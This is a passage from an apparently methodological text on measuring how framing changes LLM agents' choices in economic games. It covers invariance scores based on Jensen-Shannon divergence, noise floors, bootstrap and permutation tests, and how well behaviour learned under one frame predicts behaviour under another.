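A handful of handwritten stories may not be typical of the situations an agent will meet. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had Llama 3.3 70B write thousands of stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the topic (from sport to fifth-century politics), whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the two sides were allies, enemies or neutral. Llama wrote 100 stories for each combination, in batches of ten. After each batch, it wrote one-line summaries of the stories, and the next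 prompt included these summaries with an instruction to write something different. Without this step, it tended to repeat characters and plots.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself then chose an action in every story. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of stories about allies, 61% of those about neutral parties and 44% of those about enemies. Llama's cooperation rate ranged from 26% in sport to 75% in twenty-first-century global politics. An average over many frames can hide large effects that cancel out. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about fifth-century allies, its rate was 98% in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one.

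Robinson and Burden showed each story twice, swapping which action was A and which was B. This changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. The letter and the position changed together, so these figures don't show which of them mattered.

The method's weak point is that the stories may not all describe the same game. Robinson and Burden gave the generator a payoff table but told it not to state the payoffs, so that models would respond to the situation and not to a game they had memorised. They don't describe checking the finished stories against the table, and their published examples include clear failures. In one, two fifth-century empires choose between building up their armies and investing in their economies, and each gets "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest. These two outcomes are equally good, so there is no dilemma and no obvious cooperative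 action. Another story, about Apple and Google, gives the payoffs as "happiness" levels of 3, 0, 5 and 1, despite the instruction. Some of the differences between topics may therefore come from differences between games.

A safer method is to generate only the setting and insert the payoffs from a fixed template. Sobotka and colleagues did something similar by hand when they turned their bare game into a story about two chief executives. They kept the payoff sentences almost the same, with "adopt strategy A" in place of "play action A". Whoever checks the stories should try to recover the payoff table from each one and discard any story where this fails. This should happen before any model makes a choice, because discarding stories afterwards would let the tester remove inconvenient results.

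### Fixing the model and its settings

The tester should record the exact version of the model, as Robinson and Burden did with dated releases of GPT-4o and Claude. A general name such as "GPT-4o" may refer to a newer release a month later. If the business prompts run before an update and the friends prompts run after it, any change the update causes will look like a framing effect. Running the frames in random order guards against this. Each trial also needs a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers.

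Sampling settings must be the same for every frame, and scores from studies with different settings aren't directly comparable. For example, Robinson and Burden used a temperature of 0, while Garcia Segura and colleagues used 1. A story may also prompt longer reasoning than a table, and a tight length limit would then cut off more answers in the story frame.

The amount of reasoning a model does can change the result too. Montero-Porras and colleagues turned reasoning off in the GPT models to get the probabilities of an immediate answer. But the letter bias that Sobotka and colleagues measured was much weaker in models that reasoned first. A test without reasoning may therefore poorly predict the behavior of an agent that reasons in deployment.

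Any system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task, is part of every frame. Robinson and Burden used none. Montero-Porras and colleagues told each model that it was taking part in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. That instruction suits a payoff table with no story, but it clashes with a story in which the model is a stallholder, and it leaves open whether the model should care about anyone else's payoff. The best system prompt for testing a deployed agent is the one it will have in use, provided that the prompt's stated goal agrees with the goal in every frame.

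### Setting the number of trials

If a model cooperates with probability p in each of n independent trials, the standard error of its measured cooperation rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent chooses an action with probability p = 0.5, the standard error of its observed choice rate is about 0.09 for 30 trials and 0.03 for 300. With 30 trials per frame, a difference of 0.2 between two frames could easily be due to chance.

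Repeating a prompt can't show whether another wording of the same story would give a different result. Suppose a model's cooperation rate averages 0.5 over all possible wordings of a story, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings. Running 5 wordings 60 times each gives a standard error of about 0.09 for the story's average. Running 60 wordings 5 times each gives about 0.04 with the same 300 trials. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt adds even less, because the answer rarely changes. The cooperation rates in *Framing the Game* are therefore the shares of different stories in which a model cooperated.

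If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can read the choice distribution from a single call, as Montero-Porras and colleagues did. This removes most of the sampling error but none of the variation between wordings. It works poorly for a model that reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the model writes its final letter. The probability of that letter then reflects one line of reasoning, not the range of choices the model might have made.

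### Turning replies into actions

The program that reads the replies, called a parser, has to find the answer and translate it back into "cooperate" or "defect". A parser that takes the first capital A or B in the reply will record "A rational player would choose B" as a choice of A. Asking the agent to put only its answer on the last line avoids most such errors.

The second step needs a record of what each letter meant in each trial. Suppose the tester swaps the letters in half the trials and the parser ignores the swap. If the true cooperation rate is p, the parser reports p in one half and 1 − p in the other, which averages to 0.5 for any p. Every frame then gives the same rate, so the broken parser produces a perfect invariance score. If the tester swaps the letters in only one frame, the same mistake can turn a rate of 0.9 into 0.1 and make an invariant model look highly sensitive to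 framing.

Some replies will contain no usable answer, because the model refuses, reaches its length limit or proposes talking to the other player first. Garcia Segura and colleagues excluded such rounds from their results, which removed at most 4% of rounds. Excluding them is reasonable only when they are rare and equally common in every frame. Suppose a model gives a usable answer in all 100 trials of the business frame and cooperates in 40. In 100 trials of the friends frame, it gives only 60 usable answers, 24 of them cooperative. If the parser drops the unusable replies, the cooperation rate is 40% in both frames, although the model's behaviour has clearly changed. If all 100 replies in the friends frame had been usable, the rate there could have been anywhere from 24% to 64%.

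Asking again until the model gives a valid answer has a similar problem, since it replaces hesitant replies with whatever the model says on a later try. Blocking every token except the two valid letters guarantees a valid answer, but Garcia Segura and colleagues decided against it, partly because it can change the model's token scores in unexpected ways. A tester who reads token probabilities instead of replies faces the same problem when some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't valid answers. Montero-Porras and colleagues excluded any case in which the probabilities they could see for valid answers added up to less than 0.90.

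The better option is to treat "no valid answer" as a third action in the action distribution, so that refusing more often in one frame lowers a model's score. The tester should also report the share of unusable replies in each frame and read a sample from each to see whether the parser failed or the model gave no valid answer.

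## Computing an invariance score from choices under different frames

After a parser turns every reply into an action, the tester counts how often each action occurs under each frame. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues combine such counts into a single score between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is short, but the tester must choose how to measure the distance between frames and how to combine the distances, and these choices can change which of two models looks more stable.

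### The formula

The calculation starts with the action distribution for each frame. For example, a model that cooperates in 26 of 300 trials under a business frame has a distribution of 0.087 for cooperating and 0.913 for defecting.

The next step measures how far apart two of these distributions are. Call them p and q, and let m be their average, so that m(a) = (p(a) + q(a))/2 for every action a. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and m is

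KL(p, m) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/m(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions, and an action that the model never picks under p adds nothing. It is zero if p and m are identical. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of this quantity for the two frames:

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

D compares p and q with their average m, which gives some probability to every action that occurs under either frame, so D is always finite. Comparing p with q directly would be simpler, but KL(p, q) is infinite whenever a model sometimes picks an action under p that it never picks under q, as GPT-4 did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

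D is largest when a model's choices under the two frames have no action in common. If a model always defects in the business frame and always cooperates in the friends frame, each action is twice as likely under its own frame as under m, so both KL terms and D equal log 2. Dividing D by log 2 therefore gives a number from 0 to 1. With base-2 logarithms, D is already in this range because log 2 is 1.

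Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues take the largest divergence over all pairs of frames and subtract it from 1. For a model M and a game G, with π_f as the action distribution under frame f, the score is

R(M, G) = 1 − max D(π_f, π_f′) / log 2.

The model's overall score is the average over games, with equal weights.

DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, explain the divergence in plain terms. Suppose someone picks one of two frames by tossing a fair coin, runs the model once and shows an observer only the action. The observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the frame, and D, in base 2, is the average amount by which seeing the action reduces that uncertainty. A score of 0.9 for two frames means that seeing one action removes a tenth of the uncertainty on average.

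### Where the published scores come from

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, without running any models themselves. Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play the four games under five frames, with 300 trials for each combination of model, game and frame, for a total of 18,000 choices. One message described the scenario and a second gave the payoffs. The second message also told the model to think step by step but to answer with a single letter. A limit of 50 tokens for the GPT models and 8 for LLaMa-2 left little room for written reasoning. The letter C always meant cooperate and the prompt always listed it first, so a bias toward that letter or toward the first option would look like cooperation.

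The published scores use only the business and friends frames, which cover 24 of the 60 combinations and 7,200 of the choices. Lorè and Heydari offer their data on request, but Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues worked without the individual trials. They read each cooperation rate off the charts in the supplement and converted it to the nearest count out of 300. Where a rate looked like exactly zero or one, they recorded 0 or 300.

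The table shows the rates they recovered. They don't print scores for individual games, so the last column applies their formula to their counts.

| Model | Game | Business | Friends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.087 | 0.323 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | Snowdrift | 0.130 | 0.340 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stag Hunt | 0.167 | 0.337 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's Delight | 0.190 | 0.433 | 0.95 |
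| GPT-4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | Snowdrift | 0.000 | 0.990 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | Stag Hunt | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prisoner's Delight | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| LLaMa-2 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.033 | 0.913 | 0.32 |
| LLaMa-2 | Snowdrift | 0.140 | 0.930 | 0.48 |
| LLaMa-2 | Stag Hunt | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.74 |
| LLaMa-2 | Prisoner's Delight | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.93 |

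Counts read from a chart are approximate, but one of Lorè and Heydari's findings gives a rough check on them. They report that GPT-3.5, in the friends frame, did not cooperate significantly more in Prisoner's Delight than in the Stag Hunt. The cooperation counts read from the chart for these games are 130 and 101. A standard test on those counts gives a z-score of about 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so at least one count is probably a few trials off. An error of this size has little effect on the invariance score. Lowering the 130 to 124, for example, would raise GPT-3.5's score in Prisoner's Delight from 0.949 to 0.957.

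### Two scores by hand

GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 0 cooperative choices in business and 296 with friends, is close to the worst case. The average distribution is 0.493 for cooperating and 0.507 for defecting. In base 2, the two KL terms are:

- Business: 1 × log₂(1/0.507) = 0.981.
- Friends: 0.987 × log₂(0.987/0.493) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013/0.507) = 0.987 − 0.070 = 0.917.

Their average is 0.949, so the score is about 0.05.

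GPT-3.5 cooperated in 26 business trials and 97 trials with friends, so the average distribution is 0.205 cooperation and 0.795 defection. The KL terms are 0.075 for business and 0.055 for friends, which average 0.065. The score is therefore about 0.93, even though the cooperation rate was nearly four times as high with friends as in business.

The formula is mild here because the divergence grows with roughly the square of the change. If the two cooperation rates differ by d and their average is c, then for small d

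D / log 2 ≈ d² / (8 ln 2 × c(1 − c)).

For GPT-3.5 this gives 0.062, close to the exact value of 0.065. Halving the change would cut the divergence to about a quarter, so a model's score doesn't fall much unless its choices change a lot between frames.

A score of 0.93 can therefore sound more reassuring than it should. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives a number of choices that is enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them. With D in bits and an acceptable error rate of ε, that number is ln(1/ε)/(D ln 2). For an error rate of 5%, it is 67 choices for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-4. Someone who knew GPT-3.5's two cooperation rates could tell from 67 choices made under the same frame, with at least 95% accuracy, whether the co-player was a friend or a business counterpart.

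### Total variation distance

The simplest alternative is total variation distance, which for two actions is the difference in cooperation rates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 0.987 for GPT-4 and 0.237 for GPT-3.5. Subtracting these from 1 gives scores of 0.013 and 0.763, compared with 0.05 and 0.93 from the Jensen-Shannon formula. The choice of measure changes the score much more for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

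There is a fixed relation between them. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) derives a known result that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most log 2 times the total variation distance. The published kind of score is therefore never lower than 1 minus total variation for the same two frames. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives bounds in both directions. With two actions, the score for a given change is highest when the rates lie evenly on either side of one half, and lowest when one of them is 0 or 1. Working out both cases gives these ranges:

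| Change in cooperation rate | 1 minus total variation | Highest Jensen-Shannon score | Lowest Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The Jensen-Shannon score penalizes a shift in an action's frequency from 0% to 10% much more than one from 45% to 55%. This suits a test in which the rare action is the worrying one. For example, a buyer would care if their purchasing agent never revealed its maximum price under one frame but revealed it 10% of the time under another.

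Total variation distance is easier to convert into money or points than a Jensen-Shannon score. If the co-player's behaviour stays fixed, the change in an agent's average payoff can't exceed the total variation distance times the gap between its best and worst payoffs. Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns 5 points more than cooperating, GPT-3.5's shift of 0.237 between frames would lower its average payoff by about 1.2 points per game.

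The choice of distance can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over the four games, the Jensen-Shannon formula gives LLaMa-2 a score of 0.62 and GPT-4 a score of 0.50. With 1 minus total variation, GPT-4 is slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44. GPT-4 reversed its behaviour almost completely in two games and changed little in the other two, while LLaMa-2 spread its changes more evenly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises large changes more than proportionally, which puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage. GPT-4's lead under total variation is too small to mean much, but LLaMa-2 no longer has a clear advantage. Testers can avoid the problem by publishing the cooperation rates, so that readers can compute either measure.

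### The 30% reduction in the published scores

The scores that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report are higher than the ones in the table of games, because they shrink every effect by 30% first. They multiply each change in cooperation by 0.7, and do the same with the distance between each score and 1:

published score = 1 − 0.7 × (1 − R).

Undoing this gives a score of 1 − (1 − published score) / 0.7, and the same formula applies to the ends of the confidence intervals. The first two columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

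| Model | Published score | 95% interval | Score without the reduction | Interval without the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.967 | 0.956 to 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 0.651 | 0.639 to 0.661 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.731 | 0.710 to 0.750 | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| All three pooled | 0.783 | 0.774 to 0.790 | 0.69 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reduced the effects suggested by the charts to test whether framing would still seem to matter if the effects were much smaller. The reduction is cautious for that purpose because it works against their conclusion. It lowers the pooled change in cooperation from about 44 percentage points to 31, and the pooled score is still well below 1.

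If a reader takes the score as a measure of robustness, the 30% adjustment errs in the models' favour rather than on the side of caution. A model that always defected in business and always cooperated with friends would get a published score of 0.30, although the plain formula gives 0. GPT-4's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rise from 0.05 to 0.34. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call the 30% a stress test and warn against treating the results as corrected estimates, but a number like 0.783 is easy to quote without the warning. Someone who got 0.75 for a new model from the plain formula and compared it with 0.783 would wrongly conclude that the new model was less stable than the older ones. The comparison should be with 0.69, the older models' score from the plain formula.

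The two reductions are also inconsistent, because no single set of smaller effects would produce both reduced figures. The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of a small change, so a 30% smaller change in GPT-3.5's cooperation would move its score about half of the way to 1, not 30% of the way.

### Combining games and frames

GPT-4's invariance scores in the four games are 0.05, 0.04, 0.91 and 1.00. Their average, 0.50, doesn't describe its behaviour in any of them. The perfect score comes from Prisoner's Delight, where cooperation is dominant and GPT-4 cooperated every time under both frames. Without that game, the average would be 0.33. Because the average depends heavily on how many easy games the tester includes, listing GPT-4's scores separately is more useful.

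With more than two frames, the score can depend on whether it uses the largest divergence between any pair of frames or the average over all pairs. With two frames there is only one pair, so both methods give the same score. Suppose a model cooperates 10% of the time under four frames and 90% of the time under a fifth. The largest divergence gives a score of 0.47. The average gives 0.79, because six of the ten pairs show no difference.

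The maximum is the better choice if someone else picks the frame. A supplier seeking the largest concession needs only one wording that works, and adding ten harmless frames to the test doesn't make the agent any safer against that wording. The average suits frames that come up in ordinary work, ideally with each pair weighted by how common its frames are.

If a score is based on the maximum over pairs of frames, adding a frame can lower the score or leave it unchanged but can never raise it, because all the old pairs are still included. A model tested under twenty frames will therefore tend to score lower than an identical model tested under two. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of frames, and the tester should report which pair produced the maximum.

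For the same reason, the two-frame scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 are upper limits on the scores that all five of Lorè and Heydari's frames would give. The five-frame scores may not be much lower, because Lorè and Heydari found that every model cooperated more in the friends frame than in any other frame. The pair that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues kept therefore probably includes one end of the range of cooperation rates in most games.

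### The noise floor

A perfectly invariant model will rarely score exactly 1. If it cooperates half the time under every frame, 300 trials per frame might produce 144 cooperative choices under one frame and 157 under another. The noise floor is the average divergence that sampling alone produces.

For two actions, its size follows from the approximation given earlier. Suppose the model's true cooperation rate is c under both frames and each frame has n trials. Each measured rate has a variance of c(1 − c)/n, so the squared difference between the two rates averages 2c(1 − c)/n. Putting this in place of d² gives

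2c(1 − c)/n ÷ (8 ln 2 × c(1 − c)) = 1/(4n ln 2) ≈ 0.36/n.

The true rate cancels out, so the floor depends only on the number of trials. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, reach a more general result in work on monitoring credit-risk models. When nothing has changed, they show, the divergence in natural logarithms behaves like (1/8)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times a chi-square variable, where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. The variable has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With two actions it averages 1, which gives the same floor, and it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. These thresholds follow:

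| Trials per frame | Average divergence from chance | Divergence that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.139 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With 300 trials per frame, GPT-3.5's divergence of 0.065 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is more than fifty times the floor expected from sampling noise. With 10 trials per frame, the same divergence would be unremarkable, because even a perfectly invariant model would score below 0.86 (a divergence above 0.14) about one time in twenty.

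The floor rises with the number of categories and frames. Counting "no valid answer" as a third action doubles it, if such answers aren't too rare. Taking the maximum over many frames raises it further, because the maximum always comes from the two most extreme samples. With two actions, the expected floor for ten frames is about five times the floor for two, or roughly 0.06 with 30 trials per frame. Adding frames without adding trials therefore lowers the scores of all models, including perfectly invariant ones.

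The approximation is inaccurate when a model almost always picks the same action. Karasan and Hekimoğlu give the usual rule that each category needs an expected count of at least 5 in each sample. With 300 trials, this requires a cooperation rate between about 0.02 and 0.98, and 9 of the 24 rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recovered are outside this range. If a model cooperates 1% of the time and gets ten trials per frame, the true floor is about 0.009, a quarter of what the formula gives, and if it never cooperates, the floor is zero. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend permutation tests or bootstrap intervals in such cases.

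### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might have varied if the tester had run the same experiment again. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had only counts, not individual trials, so they used a binomial version. For GPT-3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they simulated 300 new trials of the business frame with a cooperation probability of 26/300 and 300 of the friends frame with a probability of 97/300, then recalculated the score from the simulated counts. They repeated this 10,000 times for all 24 combinations. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the simulated scores.

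The method does not account for uncertainty in observed rates of exactly 0 or 1. GPT-4 cooperated in 0 of 300 Prisoner's Dilemma trials under the business frame, so every simulated count is also 0. But a model with a true cooperation rate of 1% would produce no cooperation in 300 trials about 5% of the time. If that were GPT-4's true rate, its score in that game would be about 0.09, compared with 0.05 from the observed counts. The published interval for GPT-4 is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, since the rates in four of its eight cells are exactly 0 or 1.

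The intervals also treat the recovered counts as exact, and they cover only new trials of the same prompts. Each of Lorè and Heydari's frames had a single wording. With several wordings per frame, the tester should resample the wordings first and then the trials within each one, so that the interval covers both sources of uncertainty. In games with several rounds, one choice influences the next, so the tester should resample related choices together. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related choices.

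DeDeo and colleagues also use the bootstrap to remove the part of the divergence that comes from chance. Resampling adds about as much noise to the observed data as the original sampling added to the true distributions, so they subtract the average resampled divergence from twice the observed divergence. If a test with ten trials per frame gives a divergence of 0.050 and the resampled data average 0.086, the corrected divergence is 0.014, and the score rises from 0.95 to about 0.99.

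Corrected divergences can be negative, which makes the score greater than 1. A tester who plans to average over games should keep these scores unchanged until after averaging. Replacing them with 1 beforehand biases the average downward, because it removes chance errors that push scores above 1 but keeps those that lower them.

An ordinary bootstrap interval is a poor test of whether a model is perfectly invariant. The divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between frames push it above zero, and resampling adds more of these differences. The interval can therefore easily exclude 1, the score for perfect invariance, even when the model behaves identically under every frame.

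### Permutation tests

A permutation test deals with this question directly by creating data in which the frame cannot matter. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out such a test for any change to a prompt. They designed it for free text, so they first convert the replies into similarity scores. When the replies are choices between a few actions, the tester can skip that step:

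1. Calculate the divergence between the two frames.
2. Put all the choices from both frames into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool, deal the choices back into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the divergence again.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how often the shuffled divergence is at least as large as the real one.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + count)/(1 + B).

If the frame makes no difference, the real grouping of choices by frame is equivalent to a random grouping, so a small p-value is unlikely. The test reuses the choices already collected, so it needs no further calls to the model. It also works when cooperation rates are close to 0 or 1.

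Of GPT-3.5's 600 pooled choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 123 are cooperative. Randomly dividing the pool into two equal groups would put about 61 or 62 cooperative choices in each, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual split was 26 and 97, roughly seven standard deviations away. Almost certainly none of 9,999 shuffles would produce a split at least this uneven, which would give a p-value of 0.0001.

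If the tester had run only ten trials per frame and seen one cooperative choice in the business frame and four in the friends frame, the score would be 0.91, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's 0.93. But randomly dividing the 20 choices between the two frames would produce a split at least that uneven 30% of the time, so the result gives almost no evidence of a framing effect. It doesn't show that the model is invariant either, because ten trials per frame would miss all but very large changes.

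Testing many pairs increases the risk of a false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the twelve combinations of model and game in the table, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.004. With several frames per game, a neater option is to repeatedly shuffle the choices across all the frames and recalculate the maximum divergence each time. One test then covers every pair of frames, and it allows for the largest of several divergences tending to be higher by chance than a single one.

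Shuffling individual choices between frames is valid only if, when framing has no effect, any choice could equally well have come from any frame. This condition fails when each story has its own set of wordings, because choices made under the same wording tend to resemble each other. The tester should then shuffle whole wordings between the stories, keeping the choices made under each wording together. With five wordings for each of two stories, there are only 252 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Lowering that minimum requires more wordings rather than more trials per wording.

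Resampling and shuffling cannot detect mistakes in the recorded choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected the first version of their study because a limit on reply length had made some models return empty answers, which the parser silently replaced with fixed actions. They also fixed an error in their analysis of a bluffing game, in which players can claim a higher number than they hold, and this reversed their result on framing. In the corrected data, rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate at about 0.59 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.08 to at least 0.65. The formula of Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would give GPT-4o-mini's change a score of about 0.72.

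## Testing whether behaviour learned under one frame predicts another

An invariance score compares an agent's choices under different frames while the payoffs stay fixed. A purchasing agent, however, will meet thousands of different sets of payoffs, and two frames can produce the same cooperation rate for one set and very different rates for others. Suppose a tester varies only the largest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, and an agent cooperates this often:

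| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Business frame | Friends frame |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 14 | 20% | 40% |

At 10 points, the invariance score is 1. Pooling all the choices also gives a score of 1, because the agent cooperates 40% of the time overall in both frames. But its payoff sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices respond to payoffs, is quite different in the two frames. In the business frame the agent cooperates less as the temptation to defect grows, while in the friends frame its cooperation rate stays the same. A firm that had studied only the business frame would wrongly predict how often the agent cooperates in the friends frame at two of the three payoffs.

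With three payoff tables, the tester could calculate a score for each. That is impractical for a two-player table with eight payoffs that can each take a hundred values, because there are too many possible tables. The tester can instead fit a rule that links payoffs to choices under one frame, then check whether the same rule holds under another.

### Shifts in level and shifts in sensitivity

A frame can make an action more common at every payoff, change how strongly the agent responds to payoffs, or do both. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) separated the two effects in shopping decisions. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium product after a cue that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. For ten of the models, a regression included terms for the cue, for price or quality, and for the two multiplied together. The last term measures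 how much the cue changed the model's sensitivity to price or quality.

All twelve models chose the premium product more often after the treat cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Such cues also make people respond less to price and more to quality. Both of these changes appeared in only 26% of model-cue combinations, and both were reversed in 12%. A tester who knows how much a frame changes how often a model picks an option therefore can't assume much about how it changes the model's sensitivity to price and quality.

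Whether a change counts as level or sensitivity can depend on the units. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied the Dictator game, in which one player divides a pot of money and the other has no say. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when advising the player who divides it, and about 44% when playing that role itself. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to these shares, so in percentages this is a pure shift in level. In dollars it is a change in sensitivity, because each extra dollar in the pot adds 1 cent to the offer in one case and 44 cents in the other. (Advising someone may also imply a different goal, so the two prompts may not be equivalent.)

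Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a measure of payoff sensitivity, λ, to go with their invariance score, but report no results for it. They assume that the log-odds of cooperating equal λ times the average payoff advantage of cooperating, with each game's payoffs rescaled to a range of 1. A λ of 0 means the agent ignores the payoffs. If GPT-4's co-player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the formula gives a λ of about 17 in the business frame and 0 in the friends frame.

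GPT-4's estimate of 0 is hard to interpret. GPT-4 cooperated with friends even though defecting had a higher payoff, which makes the raw estimate negative, and the formula replaces negative values with 0. GPT-4 may have ignored the payoffs, or it may have responded to them as before but from a much higher starting level of cooperation. A single payoff table cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the payoffs have to vary within each frame.

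### Moving a fitted rule to a new frame

Dong and colleagues vary the payoffs in this way to measure behavioural portability, which is how well a rule linking payoffs to actions, fitted under some frames, describes behaviour under another equivalent frame. Their method has six steps:

1. Write many frames for one game. Within each frame, draw payoffs at random from the same ranges and collect several answers for each draw.
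2. Set aside 30% of the answers from each frame for testing.
3. Pick some frames as sources and a different one as the target. Pool the remaining 70% of the source answers and fit a linear regression, which predicts the action by multiplying each payoff by a weight and adding up the results.
4. Fit a second regression of the same form to the target frame's own 70%.
5. Use both rules to predict the answers set aside from the target frame, and measure how far the two sets of predictions differ.
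6. Repeat with many random choices of sources and target.

Without the second regression as a benchmark, a tester could not tell whether the transported rule predicts badly because the frame changed the agent's behaviour or because the agent is unpredictable under every frame. If the frame makes no difference, the two rules agree apart from sampling noise, even when a straight line describes the agent poorly, because both rules then have the same errors.

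This test works only if the payoffs come from the same ranges in every frame. If an agent's response to payoffs follows a curve, a straight line fitted to one part of it differs from a line fitted to another part. A tester who used small stakes in games framed as between friends and large stakes in games framed as between firms could therefore find a difference in an agent that ignores the frame.

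### What the distance means

For each answer set aside, the tester records a pair consisting of the rule's prediction and the agent's actual action. The two rules produce two distributions of such pairs, P and Q, and Dong and colleagues report the total variation distance between them. Suppose a criterion f gives every pair a mark between 0 and 1. Its average mark under one rule can differ from its average under the other by at most this distance:

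TV(P, Q) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, taken over every f between 0 and 1.

For example, f could be 1 if the prediction is within 10% of the action and 0 otherwise. If the distance is 0.05, the share of close predictions differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two rules. The same bound holds for every criterion of this kind, so the tester doesn't have to choose one in advance.

Take the business frame from the example as the source and the friends frame as the target. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is t, the two rules for the probability of cooperation are

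- business: 0.9 − 0.05t
- friends: 0.4.

Among friends, the business rule predicts 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three payoffs, and the benchmark predicts 0.4 for all three. With equally many trials at each payoff, the predictions match in a third of cases, and the distance is 0.67. This measure detects the change that the invariance score missed.

The distance also makes the change look larger than most practical criteria would. One criterion that reaches 0.67 gives a mark of 1 when the prediction is exactly 0.4, but nobody would use that criterion. If the tester instead treats a prediction above 0.5 as a forecast of cooperation, the transported rule is right 53% of the time and the benchmark 60%. The root-mean-square error, a standard measure of typical error, rises by about 5%, from 0.49 to 0.52.

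Both rules make predictions about the same answers, so the actions in the pairs are identical and only the predictions differ. A distance of 0.35 therefore does not mean that the agent changes 35% of its choices. It also sets no limit on how much the agent's user could lose, unlike the total variation distance between two action distributions, which limits the change in average payoff against a fixed co-player.

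### Seven tasks in forty frames

Dong and colleagues applied the method to seven one-shot tasks, with 40 rewritten frames for each. The four main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano. Each model answered under two instructions, one that asked for only the final answer and one that asked it to reason step by step first. GPT-4.1-mini then extracted the final choices. Extraction errors are unlikely to have affected the results, since a manual check of 280 extractions found no mistakes and only 196 of about 1.9 million answers yielded no choice.

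The mean distance over the four models, seven tasks and both instructions was 0.349. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest average, at 0.308, followed by GPT-4.1-nano (0.325), Llama-3.1-70B (0.328) and Gemma-3-12B (0.437). The tasks differed much more than the models did:

| Task | What the model chooses | Possible answers | Mean distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | One of two gambles | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
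| Payoff table | An action in a two-player game with random payoffs | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Beauty contest | A number, aiming for a stated multiple of the group's average | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | A contribution to a shared pool | 301 to 2,001 | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | An offer that the other player can reject | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | A gift to a passive recipient | 251 to 2,001 | 0.525 | +0.012 |
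| Trust | An amount to send to a partner, who may return some | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.525 | −0.044 |

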